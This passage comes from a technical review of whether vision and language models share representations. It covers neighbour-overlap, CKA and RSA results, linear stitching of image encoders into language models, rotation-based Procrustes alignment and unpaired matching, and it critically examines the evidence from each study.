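The standard test also assumes that images and captions match one-to-one, which isn't always true in real collections. In the English part of WIT, before Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates, 7.1% of captions belonged to more than one image and 24.6% of images had more than one caption.

They tested what happens to the score when this assumption fails. Adding generated images to a caption had much the same effect as adding captions to a photograph. With 12 images for each text prompt, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012. The score also fell with real images and captions, both when they went from one to five images for each of 4,975 WIT captions and when they went from one to five captions for each of 4,975 images.

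Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. As with extra captions, images that share a caption tend to fill one another's neighbour lists, where they can't count as matches. If an image has $r$ such companions among its ten nearest neighbours, its highest possible score is

$$\frac{10-r}{10}.$$

With five images per caption, each image has four companions that share its caption, and the score can't exceed 0.6. With 12 images per caption, the companions can fill all ten places, and even two perfectly aligned models would score zero. CKA and RSA again hardly changed. Leaving an item's companions out of both lists would remove the limit, and any remaining fall in the score would be more informative.

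*Many to Many Yet Convergent* (He, 2025) reports that averaging over several images and several captions of the same concept gave much better alignment than using individual image-caption pairs. Averaging loses the details of any single photograph, such as its background, so this result fits the view that models agree better about concepts than about individual pictures, but it doesn't show that they agree about the details.

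### Agreement within a category

Koepke and colleagues tested agreement on detail more directly with ImageNet photographs, whose category labels show whether each model finds a sensible neighbour. They took one query photograph from each of the 1,000 categories and searched for its nearest neighbour in a gallery with 1 to 49 other photographs per category. Gemini wrote the captions, which averaged 981 words.

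With 49 photographs per category, the photograph nearest to the query in DINOv2 was from the query's category 46.1% of the time, and the nearest caption in OpenLLaMA was 58.0% of the time. The two models had the same item as nearest neighbor for only about 11% of queries. Koepke and colleagues take this as evidence that both models represent the photographs well but arrange the photographs within a category differently.

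But 11% is much more than agreement on categories alone would give. Even if both models always picked the same category, random choices among its 49 photographs would coincide only 2% of the time. Unless near-duplicates explain the rest, the models must agree to some extent on which photographs within a category are alike. A test in which the captions contained only the category's name supports this. The language model could not tell photographs of the same category apart, and the score fell from 0.42 to near zero as more photographs were added to each category.

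The models also agreed about similarities between categories. With one photograph per category in the gallery, they chose the same item for 23.1% of queries. That item was from the right category for 11.7% of queries and from a wrong one for 11.4%, such as when both chose a library as the nearest neighbour of a bookshop.

Koepke and colleagues also compared vision-language agreement on ImageNet with the agreement between two vision models, which they call the vision ceiling.

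| Measure | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, all photographs | 83 to 92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51 to 58% |
| RSA, within each category | 77 to 85% |

They conclude that coarse agreement persists but fine-grained agreement does not. If "fine-grained" means the order of similar items within a category, the last row fits this conclusion poorly. Vision-language agreement should then be furthest from the ceiling within categories, but it is closer to it there than for RSA over the whole collection.

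Agreement between vision and language models can be low even when it is a high share of the ceiling, because the ceiling, which is the agreement between two vision models, may itself be lower within categories. Two vision models may also disagree about which of two similar spaniels is closer to a third. In an invented example, vision and language might score 0.50 against a ceiling of 0.90 over the whole collection (56%), and 0.32 against a ceiling of 0.40 within categories (80%). Agreement within categories would be lower in absolute terms, but most of the shortfall would also occur between two vision models.

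Disagreement within categories also can't explain the low RSA over the whole collection. With 15 photographs from each of 1,000 categories, fewer than one pair in a thousand shares a category. The RSA therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons across categories, such as whether a particular goldfish is more like a particular trombone or bathtub. Two vision models agree on such comparisons much more than a vision model and a language model do.

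Neighbour overlap gives more support to the original summary. With one ImageNet photograph per category in the gallery, two vision models shared 48 to 68% of their ten nearest neighbours, and with 20 per category they shared 73 to 82%. Vision-language pairs stayed far below both ranges at every caption length. They therefore come fairly close to the vision ceiling when ordering all the photographs in a category, but not when picking the nearest few from the whole gallery. RSA within a category compares only photographs from that category, while a neighbour search can also pick photographs from the wrong one. The two results are compatible, but together they show that "fine-grained disagreement" is too simple a description.

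### Three directions carry most of the broad agreement

CKA and RSA over the whole collection give very different shares of the ceiling because CKA gives more weight to the directions along which items vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and ranks them by how much of the variation they explain. Koepke and colleagues kept only the leading directions in each model, then gradually added the others, remeasuring agreement at each step.

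RSA between DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B peaked at about 0.75 with only three directions from each model and fell to 0.55 with all directions, while CKA fell by only 0.01. The three directions carried only 27% and 31% of the variation in the two models. Across 12 language models, RSA was highest with three directions in 23 of 24 comparisons. For pairs of models of the same kind, including all directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02.

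Koepke and colleagues don't describe these three directions, but on ImageNet the directions probably separate broad categories, such as animals from man-made objects. A collection of only birds would have different leading directions, and the number needed to reach the peak might also change.

The top three directions alone reproduced each model's own ordering of distances with a correlation of about 0.7, and adding the remaining directions kept raising the correlation. Koepke and colleagues therefore conclude that the remaining directions hold real structure that the other kind of model never matches.

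"Never" is probably too strong. Suppose the top three directions and the remaining ones contribute independently to the distances. A correlation of 0.7 with the full distances then means that the top three account for about half of the variation in distance, since $0.7^2=0.49$. If the models agreed at 0.75 on that half and not at all on the other, overall RSA would be about

$$0.49\times0.75\approx0.37.$$

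The measured value was 0.55, which would require a correlation of about 0.36 on the rest. This estimate is rough, because RSA uses ranks and the contributions may not be independent. But it suggests that the models agree weakly on the remaining structure, which would fit their agreement within categories.

Adding the remaining directions reduced RSA less when Koepke and colleagues compared category averages (by 0.05 to 0.08) than when they compared single photographs (by 0.10 to 0.25). Much of the disagreement therefore concerns details that distinguish a photograph from the average of its category, even though it mostly affects comparisons between categories.

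*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* also finds that pairs of items with cosine similarities between 0.0 and 0.6 contribute most to alignment. These pairs range from unrelated to moderately similar, so near-identical items contribute less. However, the range of cosine values differs between models, so these limits don't correspond to the same degree of similarity in every model.

### A shared subspace of about 100 dimensions

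Three directions are enough for broad agreement, but not for agreement on neighbours. Herbst and colleagues applied PCA to each layer of each model separately, and most of the agreement on neighbours survived when they compressed the language models to about 100 dimensions. On WIT-1024, keeping 40% of the variation preserved or slightly raised the score for most models, while very strong compression made it collapse. On DOCCI, which has longer captions, the models needed a larger share of the variation, but 100 dimensions in the language models still preserved most of the score.

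The two numbers differ because they measure different things. Three directions can separate animals from buildings and order many of the larger distances, and RSA depends mostly on these coarse differences. They aren't enough to identify an item's ten nearest neighbours among a thousand, because too many unrelated items would fall close together.

Herbst and colleagues infer that the shared structure lies in a fairly small subspace and that the directions compression removes mainly hold noise or information specific to one kind of model. Some scores rose slightly after compression, which supports this inference because removing useful shared information would lower them.

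It's less certain that the shared part has 100 dimensions. PCA keeps the directions in which a single model's representations vary most, whether or not the other model has anything similar. Some of the 100 dimensions may therefore be specific to language, and the discarded dimensions may contain some shared information.

A space of 100 dimensions is also large enough to preserve many distances, whatever they represent. Even a random projection onto 100 dimensions typically changes a distance by only about 7%. If compression to 100 dimensions leaves most of a language model's own neighbours in place, it will also preserve most of the neighbours it shares with a vision model. To tell whether the shared part is unusually compact, we would need to measure how quickly each model loses its own neighbours under the same compression. If the vision-language score stayed intact at fewer dimensions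 than a model's own neighbour lists did, that would be stronger evidence for a small shared subspace.

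## A single linear layer from image features into a language model

Mutual k-NN and the other similarity scores compare two models without any further training. In model stitching, researchers instead join two models with a small trained part and check whether the combination works. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) credits the idea to a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who judged how similar two networks were by how well one could use the other's internal vectors.

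To stitch an image encoder to a language model, researchers freeze both and train one matrix $P$ between them:

1. The encoder turns a photograph into $k$ vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$, often one per image patch.
2. The matrix turns each of them into a vector of the size the language model uses for its input tokens.
3. The language model receives these vectors ahead of the caption, where it would normally receive words, and predicts the caption token by token.
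4. Training adjusts only $P$, to make the correct caption $w_1, w_2,\dots$ more probable.

Training therefore minimizes

$$L(P)=-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid Pv_1,\dots,Pv_k,\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

In this formula, the matrix $P$ only has to produce inputs that make the language model output the right words, so $Pv$ need not resemble the vector of any word or caption.

### Earlier maps between words and pictures

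Linear maps between words and pictures predate large language models. *Learning to Predict* (Collell, Zhang and Moens, 2017) cites work from 2013 and 2014 that used a linear map from image vectors to word vectors to classify pictures of things missing from the training set.

In *Unveiling the Dreams of Word Embeddings*, Lazaridou, Bernardi and colleagues (2015) fitted a matrix that predicted image features from word vectors for about 5,000 things. They applied it to 472 other words and used software to turn the predicted features into images. When people had to choose between the right word for an image and a random one, a median of 75% chose correctly. When they had to choose between the images for two closely related things, such as a mandarin and a pumpkin, they showed no significant preference in 409 of the 472 cases. The images were crude, so the software may have lost some of the detail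 in the predicted features.

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) connected an image encoder to a text-only language model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the language model fixed and trained the encoder from scratch on captioned pictures. The system, Frozen, correctly answered 29.5% of the questions in VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and 38.2% after four worked examples. The same system trained on blacked-out images scored 26.2% and 33.3%, so the pictures added only three to five percentage points.

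Frozen showed that a text-only model can use image input without any change to its weights. But the image encoder learned its features from the language model's errors, so it could adapt to that model. Frozen's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a vision model and a language model trained separately would have compatible representations.

### Three image encoders and GPT-J

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, froze both models and trained only the matrix. The language model was GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They compared three image encoders that had received different amounts of language supervision:

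- BEIT learned to predict hidden parts of images, without labels or captions. It gives 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers per image.
- NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort images into ImageNet's categories. It gives 2 vectors of 2,048 numbers.
- CLIP had the most language supervision. This version gives 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers.

GPT-J's input vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has about 4.2 million entries for BEIT and 12.6 million for CLIP. Training made about nine passes through CC3M, a collection of about 3 million web images with captions made from their alternative text.

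As controls, they trained matrices for encoders with random weights and for a version of BEIT further trained on ImageNet labels. They compared the results with those of MAGMA, a system that uses the same CLIP encoder and GPT-J but also trains the encoder and small modules inside the language model.

The table gives caption scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2. CIDEr-D scores a caption higher when it shares informative words with human captions. CLIPScore uses CLIP to rate how well a caption fits the image, so a nearly correct caption still gets some credit.

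| Image encoder | CIDEr-D | CLIPScore | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | 4.8 | 49.5 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 63.6 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 68.9 | 27.6% | 39.2% |
| BEIT, further trained on labels | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 76.2 | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| MAGMA | 47.5 | 75.3 | 24.6% | 41.5% |

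The captions are the better evidence. BEIT was trained without language supervision, but GPT-J wrote far better captions from its features than from a random encoder's. BEIT's score was about a third of the way from the random encoder's to CLIP's on CIDEr-D, and about halfway on CLIPScore. Training only the matrix was enough for CLIP to score higher than MAGMA, which also trains other parts of the model.

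However, language supervision made a large difference. Further training on ImageNet labels more than doubled BEIT's CIDEr-D score with no change to its architecture. The best results therefore come from encoders trained with language supervision, which provide weaker evidence about vision alone. The comparison is also imperfect because Merullo and colleagues did not control for the number of vectors per image, which ranged from 2 to 196.

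The question-answering scores mostly reflect GPT-J's guesses from the wording of the question. With four examples, a random encoder did about as well as no image at all, and BEIT's features lowered accuracy by five points. For questions that began "what sport is", accuracy rose from 22% without the image to 37% with BEIT and 68% with CLIP, but for "how many" questions it fell from 34% to 19% with BEIT and 23% with CLIP. BEIT's features gave GPT-J some information about the scene but also disrupted guesses that had often been right.

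### Right category, wrong name

Merullo and colleagues then examined the mistakes, using 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. GPT-J's caption named the right animal for 59% of the photographs with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet-50, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with a random encoder. Wrong captions often named a similar animal, such as a rabbit instead of a squirrel.

Merullo and colleagues measured how similar the wrong animals were to the correct ones using the distance between the two words in WordNet, converted to a score of at most 1. The wrong animals averaged about 0.8 for all three trained encoders. They concluded that BEIT passes on coarse perceptual information even when it doesn't pass on the exact kind of animal.

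The animal scores support this only weakly. An appendix table has a "Random" column, apparently for animals picked at random, with values from 0.71 to 0.80. Most of the 50 animals are mammals, so almost any wrong answer is close in WordNet. The wrong animals also shared 59 to 68% of 85 annotated properties with the right ones, but that overlap also depends on how much any two of these animals have in common.

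The results for everyday objects give better support. For common nouns in COCO captions, random words scored only about 0.4. Captions made with BEIT scored about as high as those made with the other encoders, or higher, in four of the five groups of nouns. With BEIT, GPT-J might miss a bus but still mention another vehicle.

Some of the missing detail was probably never available to the matrix. When Merullo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoders' features, the classifiers using BEIT's features typically did worse than those using the other two encoders'. GPT-J may also have added details of its own. If it recognizes a beach, it may mention a sandcastle, whether or not the picture shows one, because the two often occur together in text.

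### From language back to images

*Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2023) added a map in the opposite direction. Its system, FROMAGe, joins CLIP to OPT-6.7B, a text-only language model. For image input, it uses one matrix, as Merullo and colleagues did. For image output, it adds a special token to the end of the caption and takes that token's vector from the last layer. One matrix reduces this vector to 256 numbers, and another does the same for CLIP's image vector. Training then matches captions with images, as in CLIP.

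One test of FROMAGe used illustrated stories, each with five photographs and five captions, where the task was to find the last photograph. Given only that photograph's caption, FROMAGe ranked the right image first 11.3% of the time, and CLIP 11.9%. With all five captions, FROMAGe rose to 11.9% and CLIP fell to 5.9%. When the search excluded the story's earlier photographs, FROMAGe scored 13.2% with the five captions and 18.2% with the first four photographs as well.

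A linear map can therefore extract enough from a language model's output to find a matching picture. FROMAGe doesn't test whether this works with a purely visual encoder, because it uses CLIP. FROMAGe also maps both models' outputs into a new 256-dimensional space, and retrieval can work well there even if items don't have the same neighbours in the two original spaces.

### What a working matrix implies

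Merullo and colleagues conclude that language and vision models learn "conceptually similar representation spaces". They start from the fact that GPT-J can describe images it receives through the matrix, even though both models are frozen and neither could have learned to fit the other. A matrix can rotate, stretch or drop directions, but it can't separate categories that are tangled together in the encoder's features. The encoder must therefore already distinguish the things that GPT-J names, and GPT-J must respond to those distinctions. The experiments support the argument up to this point.

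It doesn't follow that the two models arrange the concepts alike. Suppose that for each category $c$, some direction $a_c$ in the encoder's space gives $a_c\cdot v=1$ for pictures of that category and 0 for all others. Suppose also that an input vector $b_c$ makes the language model write the category's name. Then the matrix

$$P=\sum_c b_c\,a_c^{\top}$$

turns every picture of category $c$ into $Pv=b_c$, and the language model names it correctly. The vectors $b_c$ can be anywhere. The language model could place squirrels next to lorries and far from rabbits, and the matrix would work just as well.

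BEIT's vectors have 1,024 numbers each, which leaves room for many such directions, and a matrix with millions of entries can map them to almost any set of inputs. The main concern is that the matrix learns during training which pictures go with which words, so the two models' representations don't need to correspond beforehand. Memorization is less of a concern, because the captions also fit new photographs.

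Near misses can also happen under this arrangement. If BEIT gives squirrels and rabbits similar vectors, a picture of a squirrel will partly activate the direction for rabbits, and the language model may write "rabbit". This mistake reflects similarity in the vision model, regardless of how the language model organizes its own representations.

Leaving out whole categories would be a better test. Researchers could remove every caption that mentions a zebra, train the matrix, and check whether the language model still names zebras. Success would suggest that the matrix relies on shared structure rather than only linking known categories to known names. Lazaridou and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2015 with their 472 new words and found that broad categories carried over but most finer distinctions did not.

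A matrix that works may also change which items are close together. Collell and colleagues found this with a matrix that maps word vectors to image features. They compared the similarity of the vectors before and after the mapping with people's ratings of how alike two things look. For pairs in which at least one word had no training images, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.65. On a general test of related words, it fell from 0.71 to 0.40. The word vectors evidently contained information about appearance that had little effect on the distances between them until the matrix gave it more weight.

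The direction of the map also matters. Suppose one model distinguishes 50 animals, and another only distinguishes land animals from sea animals. A map from the first to the second can work perfectly, but no map can recover the 50 animals from the second. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore argues that two models are functionally similar only if stitching works both ways. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that a one-way test can make models look similar even when they rely on different features of their inputs. FROMAGe has maps both ways, but it doesn't meet the two-way condition because its map from language leads to a new retrieval space rather than back to the image encoder's own.

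*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* uses the alignment of two models' similarity tables to put an upper limit on the error after stitching. This theoretical result means that close alignment helps to guarantee that stitching works, but it doesn't support the inference Merullo and colleagues needed, from successful stitching to alignment.

Their appendix suggests that stitching can work where a similarity measure shows little agreement. They applied a version of RSA to captioned photographs of ten kinds of animal and found a very low correlation between GPT-J and the image encoders. But they represented each caption by its last token, and Huh and colleagues also found no strong alignment when they did the same. The low correlation may therefore reflect a poor summary of the captions.

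### Where image features become word-like

The language model also has many layers that can reinterpret the matrix's output. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied BEIT combined with GPT-J to find out whether the matrix itself translates images into words.

They took the matrix's output for 1,000 COCO images and found the five tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary nearest to each vector. These tokens (CLIPScore 19.17) described the images no better than tokens chosen the same way from random vectors (19.22), and worse than nouns from human captions (27.89). The inputs GPT-J receives therefore don't resemble the words for what is in the picture.

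Schwettmann and colleagues then looked for neurons inside GPT-J that translate image features into words. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the main noun in the caption by multiplying its activity by how strongly the noun's score responds to a small change in that activity. They also worked out which words each neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14, for example, responds to horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the neurons with the highest estimated contributions were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

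Disabling the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, changed the captions and reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

This is good evidence that GPT-J's layers turn the image input into words. It is weaker evidence that the matrix's output contains no concepts, because a vector can carry usable information about a horse without being near the token "horse".

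Later studies found the change at different depths. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2B with one linear layer. They analysed Gemma's internal vectors with sparse autoencoders trained only on text. These networks learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a small number of active features, many with a recognizable topic. In early layers, the autoencoders rebuilt the image vectors poorly, and the strongest features rarely matched the picture. The reconstructions and the matches both improved until about layer 18 of 26.

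In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this pattern depends on the language model. They used CLIP and two purely visual encoders, DINOv2 and I-JEPA. Image vectors came to resemble text vectors in the later layers of Gemma models, but not in Llama-3.1-8B.

The pattern also depends on how researchers train the matrix. When Kravets and colleagues added a penalty for image vectors that the text autoencoders couldn't rebuild, the image vectors resembled text from the start in every language model they tested. Features that matched the picture became about three times as common. Most benchmark scores improved with Llama, but the smallest Gemma model usually did slightly worse. The same pair of frozen models can therefore work together through different matrices, only some of which produce word-like vectors early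 on.

### Larger and newer language models

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, applied stitching to much larger text-only models, including the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Their results bear less directly on the linear claim because they used a small nonlinear network, with about 50 million parameters, instead of a matrix. Their image encoder also came from a model that handles both images and text.

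GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, and 42.3% without the images. Random guessing would score 12.2%. Images helped much less on tasks that required comparing several pictures, raising accuracy only from 37.8% to 39.6%. Each training example contained only one image.

With the same encoder, the Qwen3 models' accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion, then levelled off at 43.4% at 32 billion. Larger models may reason better about the same visual information, so this doesn't show that they are more aligned with vision.

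Lee and colleagues argue that the vision side, not the language model, supplies the concepts, and that GLM-5.2's layers only translate them into its vocabulary. A linear classifier on the small network's output could already separate an object from its background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GLM-5.2's 78 layers raised that score by at most 0.03.

They also examined a picture of a dog on grass. When they read each layer's vectors as if they came from the final layer, "dog" appeared only in the middle layers. When they instead estimated how each vector would affect the final score for "dog", the dog was recognizable by layer 12. The second method includes the effect of all the remaining layers, so an early reading of "dog" could mean that the concept is already there or that later layers will produce it.

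These findings are compatible with those of Schwettmann and colleagues, because the input can contain information about the object in a form that is still unlike that of words. Lee and colleagues found that the cosine between the average image vector and the average text vector in GLM-5.2 rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. The averages show that the two groups move into the same region, but not that individual images end up near the right words.

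Another of their measurements suggests that a stitch can succeed without similarity at the input layer. To initialize the small network, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map with an offset between the token vectors of Kimi and those of Qwen3 models, using about 95,000 tokens that both vocabularies contain. On tokens left out of the fit, the map's error was 77 to 89% of the error from predicting zero every time. Even two language models' input vectors for the same tokens were far from linearly equivalent, yet the stitched models worked after further training.

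## Matching the two spaces by rotation or without paired examples

An orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect vectors, so it preserves the distances between them, unlike the unconstrained matrices used in stitching. If it brings pictures close to their names, the distances between the pictures must already have resembled the distances between the names.

The orthogonal matrix is stricter than a free one mainly because it preserves distances. It still has many parameters to fit. For vectors of 768 numbers, it has 294,528 degrees of freedom, compared with 589,824 for a free matrix, so researchers have to test it on new items too. When the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, researchers use a matrix with orthonormal rows, which drops some directions and rotates the rest. This test is slightly weaker because dropping directions can shorten distances.

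Matching without pairs is even stricter. A program receives a collection of pictures and one of texts, without any information about which belong together. It has to match them using only how the items within each collection are arranged relative to one another.

### Finding the best rotation

With known pairs, finding the best orthogonal matrix is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. For image vectors $a_i$ and text vectors $b_i$, it asks for

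$$\hat R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\;\sum_i\lVert Ra_i-b_i\rVert^2.$$

A rotation doesn't change the length of any vector, so the error depends on $R$ only through the inner products $b_i\cdot Ra_i$. The best rotation makes their sum as large as possible, and three steps find it:

1. Add up the products of the paired vectors to get the matrix $M=\sum_i b_i a_i^\top$.
2. Split $M$ by singular value decomposition into $M=USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ only stretches along the axes.
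3. Leave out the stretching, which gives $\hat R=UV^\top$.

Suppose a vision model places a picture of a horse at (2, 0) and one of a boat at (0, 1), while a language model places the two words at (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $V$ is the identity, so $\hat R$ is the first matrix on the right, a quarter turn. It maps both pictures exactly onto their words. If the word "boat" were at (−3, 0) instead, the best rotation would still be a quarter turn, and the picture of the boat would land two units short. A matrix not restricted to rotations would triple the length in that direction and fit perfectly, which would hide the difference between the models.

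### From pictures of a concept to its name

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested this with 14 vision models and 14 language models. They represented each concept by the average vector of its pictures, and each name by its average vector across Wikipedia sentences. The concepts came from ImageNet-21K, excluding the 1,000 categories in the smaller ImageNet collection used to train the vision models. When the vision and language vectors had different numbers of dimensions, the researchers reduced the larger ones with PCA.

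They fitted the rotation on 70% of the concepts. For each remaining concept, they rotated its image vector and looked for the nearest names among 79,059 words and phrases. With the best pair of models, the label-trained ResNet152 and OPT-30B, the correct name was among the 100 nearest for 64.1% of concepts, compared with 0.15% by chance. The nearest name was correct for about one concept in twenty. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the correct name was among the ten nearest, one in five and about a third.

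Two controls make a trivial explanation unlikely. Mapping pictures to the length and frequency of their names gave only 0.6%, and shuffling the word vectors gave 0.1%. The rotation also can't have memorized the test concepts' names, which was the main worry about free matrices. However, the split was random, so the training concepts could include ones closely related to a test concept.

Even MAE, which learns without labels, had the right name among the nearest 100 for about 55% of concepts when paired with OPT-30B.

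A hundred neighbours cover a broad range of meanings. For a picture of a carabiner, the metal clip that climbers use, the nearest names included the correct one but also "clamp", "wrench" and "screwdriver". For a royal palm, they included "palais", "palazzo" and "palisades", which suggests that the language model arranges names partly by spelling.

Larger language models scored higher within each family, with no sign of levelling off. Vision model size mattered less. Vector length may explain part of the language model trend, since the smallest language models also have the shortest vectors and the image vectors had to be compressed to match them.

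The table shows which concepts were hardest for ResNet152 and OPT-30B. It gives the percentage of names found among the nearest 100.

| Property | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings (1, 2–3, 4 or more) | 57.2 | 39.6 | 25.4 |
| Variation in the word's contexts | 67.6 | 65.1 | 43.7 |
| Variation among the pictures | 70.5 | 63.4 | 58.4 |
| Frequency of the word | 64.0 | 56.1 | 24.7 |

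The average vector for a word with several meanings may lie between those meanings, while the word's pictures usually show only one. Common words tend to have more meanings, which may be why they did so badly. The effect of varied pictures was less consistent and mostly disappeared with another vision model, SegFormer.

The rotation also carried over to other parts of speech. After fitting it on nouns alone, Li and colleagues found the right word among the nearest 100 for 57% of adjectives and 61% of verbs with the same two models. This search was easier because it covered only 1,690 words, which puts chance at about 6%.

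### A captioner joined by one map

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* describes an image captioner that depends on a rotation. Its image encoders are DINOv2 and DINOv3, and its text encoder is a small model that learned to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same picture. The researchers trained a decoder on text alone to reconstruct a caption from its vector with noise added.

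To caption a photograph, the system computes the image vector, applies one map with orthonormal rows and passes the result to the decoder. The researchers fitted only this map on image-caption pairs, using about 30,000 from the Flickr30k collection.

The best version reached a CIDEr score of 0.838 on COCO, or 83.8 on the scale that Merullo and colleagues used for a related score. Part of such a score can come from learning the style of COCO captions. A simpler version, whose decoder was trained on COCO captions, scored 0.668. With a random rotation, it scored only 0.038, so the image information was essential.

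The researchers also replaced the rotation with less restricted maps, fitted on the same Flickr pairs.

| Map | CIDEr on Flickr | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Unconstrained matrix | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Two-layer network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The unconstrained matrix did slightly better than the rotation on the collection used to fit it and much worse on the other. We would expect this if the two spaces share distances and the extra freedom mainly captures peculiarities of Flickr. But a rotation is also less prone to overfitting, which could help even if the distances matched only roughly. Penalizing large entries in the unconstrained matrix would show how much of its shortfall on the other collection comes from overfitting.

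The rotation matched the two spaces only roughly. Afterward, an image vector and the vector of its own caption had an average cosine of about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. The decoder could work with such vectors because the researchers had added enough noise in training to produce the same average cosine.

The text encoder is also not a typical language-only model. An image captioner wrote two of the three texts the encoder received for each picture, so those two carry information from a model trained on images and text together. When the researchers used only the original alternative text and a text-only paraphrase, alignment on WIT-1024 fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

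### Matching shuffled captions

Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, used similarity tables instead of a map. They compared DINOv2 with All-Roberta-large-v1, a text encoder trained on pairs of sentences, using 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions. CKA was 0.72 when the photographs were matched with their own captions. It fell to 0.27 when they shuffled 40% of the items and to 0.01 when they shuffled all of them.

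If the correct pairing gives the highest CKA, it should be possible to recover the pairing by searching for the order of captions that maximizes CKA:

1. Compute the centred similarity tables $\bar K$ for the photographs and $\bar L$ for the captions.
2. Propose an order $\pi$, which gives photograph $i$ the caption $\pi(i)$.
3. For every two photographs, multiply their similarity by the similarity of the two captions assigned to them, and add up the products.
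4. Look for the order with the largest total:

$$\max_\pi\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

Reordering the captions changes only the numerator of CKA, so the ordering with the largest total also has the highest CKA. Finding that ordering is a quadratic assignment problem because each term in the total depends on two assignments of captions to photographs. Whether a caption suits a photograph therefore depends on where the other captions go.

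Take photographs of a cat, a dog and an aeroplane, with similarities of 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and aeroplane, and 0.1 for dog and aeroplane. Suppose the similarities between their captions are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in the same order. Ignoring the centring and counting each pair once, the correct matching scores

$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3+0.1\times0.1=0.63.$$

Swapping the cat and dog captions gives 0.61, while the other four orders give at most 0.39. The aeroplane is easy to identify, but telling the cat from the dog depends on a very small difference that a few unusual pictures could reverse.

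With 500 captions, there are more than $10^{1134}$ possible orders, and no known method finds the best one efficiently in every case. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore gave their program 320 correct pairs as fixed points and had it match 500 other photographs with their captions. With DINOv2 as the vision model, it matched 66.0% correctly, compared with 0.2% by chance. With CLIP's own image and text encoders, it matched 97.1% correctly.

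A linear map fitted on 320 pairs matched only 45.1%. That comparison favours the matching method, because its 320 pairs were chosen to cover the collection evenly, while the linear map's were random. In a separate test, choosing pairs this way raised the matching method's accuracy from 57.3% to 65.5%, so the selection could explain some but probably not all of the gap. On classification into 100 ImageNet categories, the linear map did better than a related method based on CKA, with 73.5% accuracy against 67.7% for DINOv2.

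Maniparambil and colleagues also divided each entry of the vectors by its standard deviation before comparing them, which raised accuracy from 48.8% to 57.3%. This step needs no paired examples, but it changes the distances between vectors. The method therefore relies on agreement that is partly hidden in the original vectors, and simply rotating those vectors would not give the same benefit.

### Ten categories and no pairs

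Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, removed the known pairs altogether. They averaged the image vectors of each category and, separately, the vectors of several phrases that name it. They then looked for the matching with the smallest total mismatch in distances,

$$\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\left(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert-\lVert y_{\pi(i)}-y_{\pi(j)}\rVert\right)^2,$$

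where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the averages for pictures and names. This measure is called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

With ten categories, a computer can check all 3,628,800 possible matchings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, DINOv2 reached 80% accuracy with the text encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. On CINIC-10, which has the same categories but uses ImageNet pictures, it reached 100% with All-Roberta-large-v1. Chance is 10% for both.

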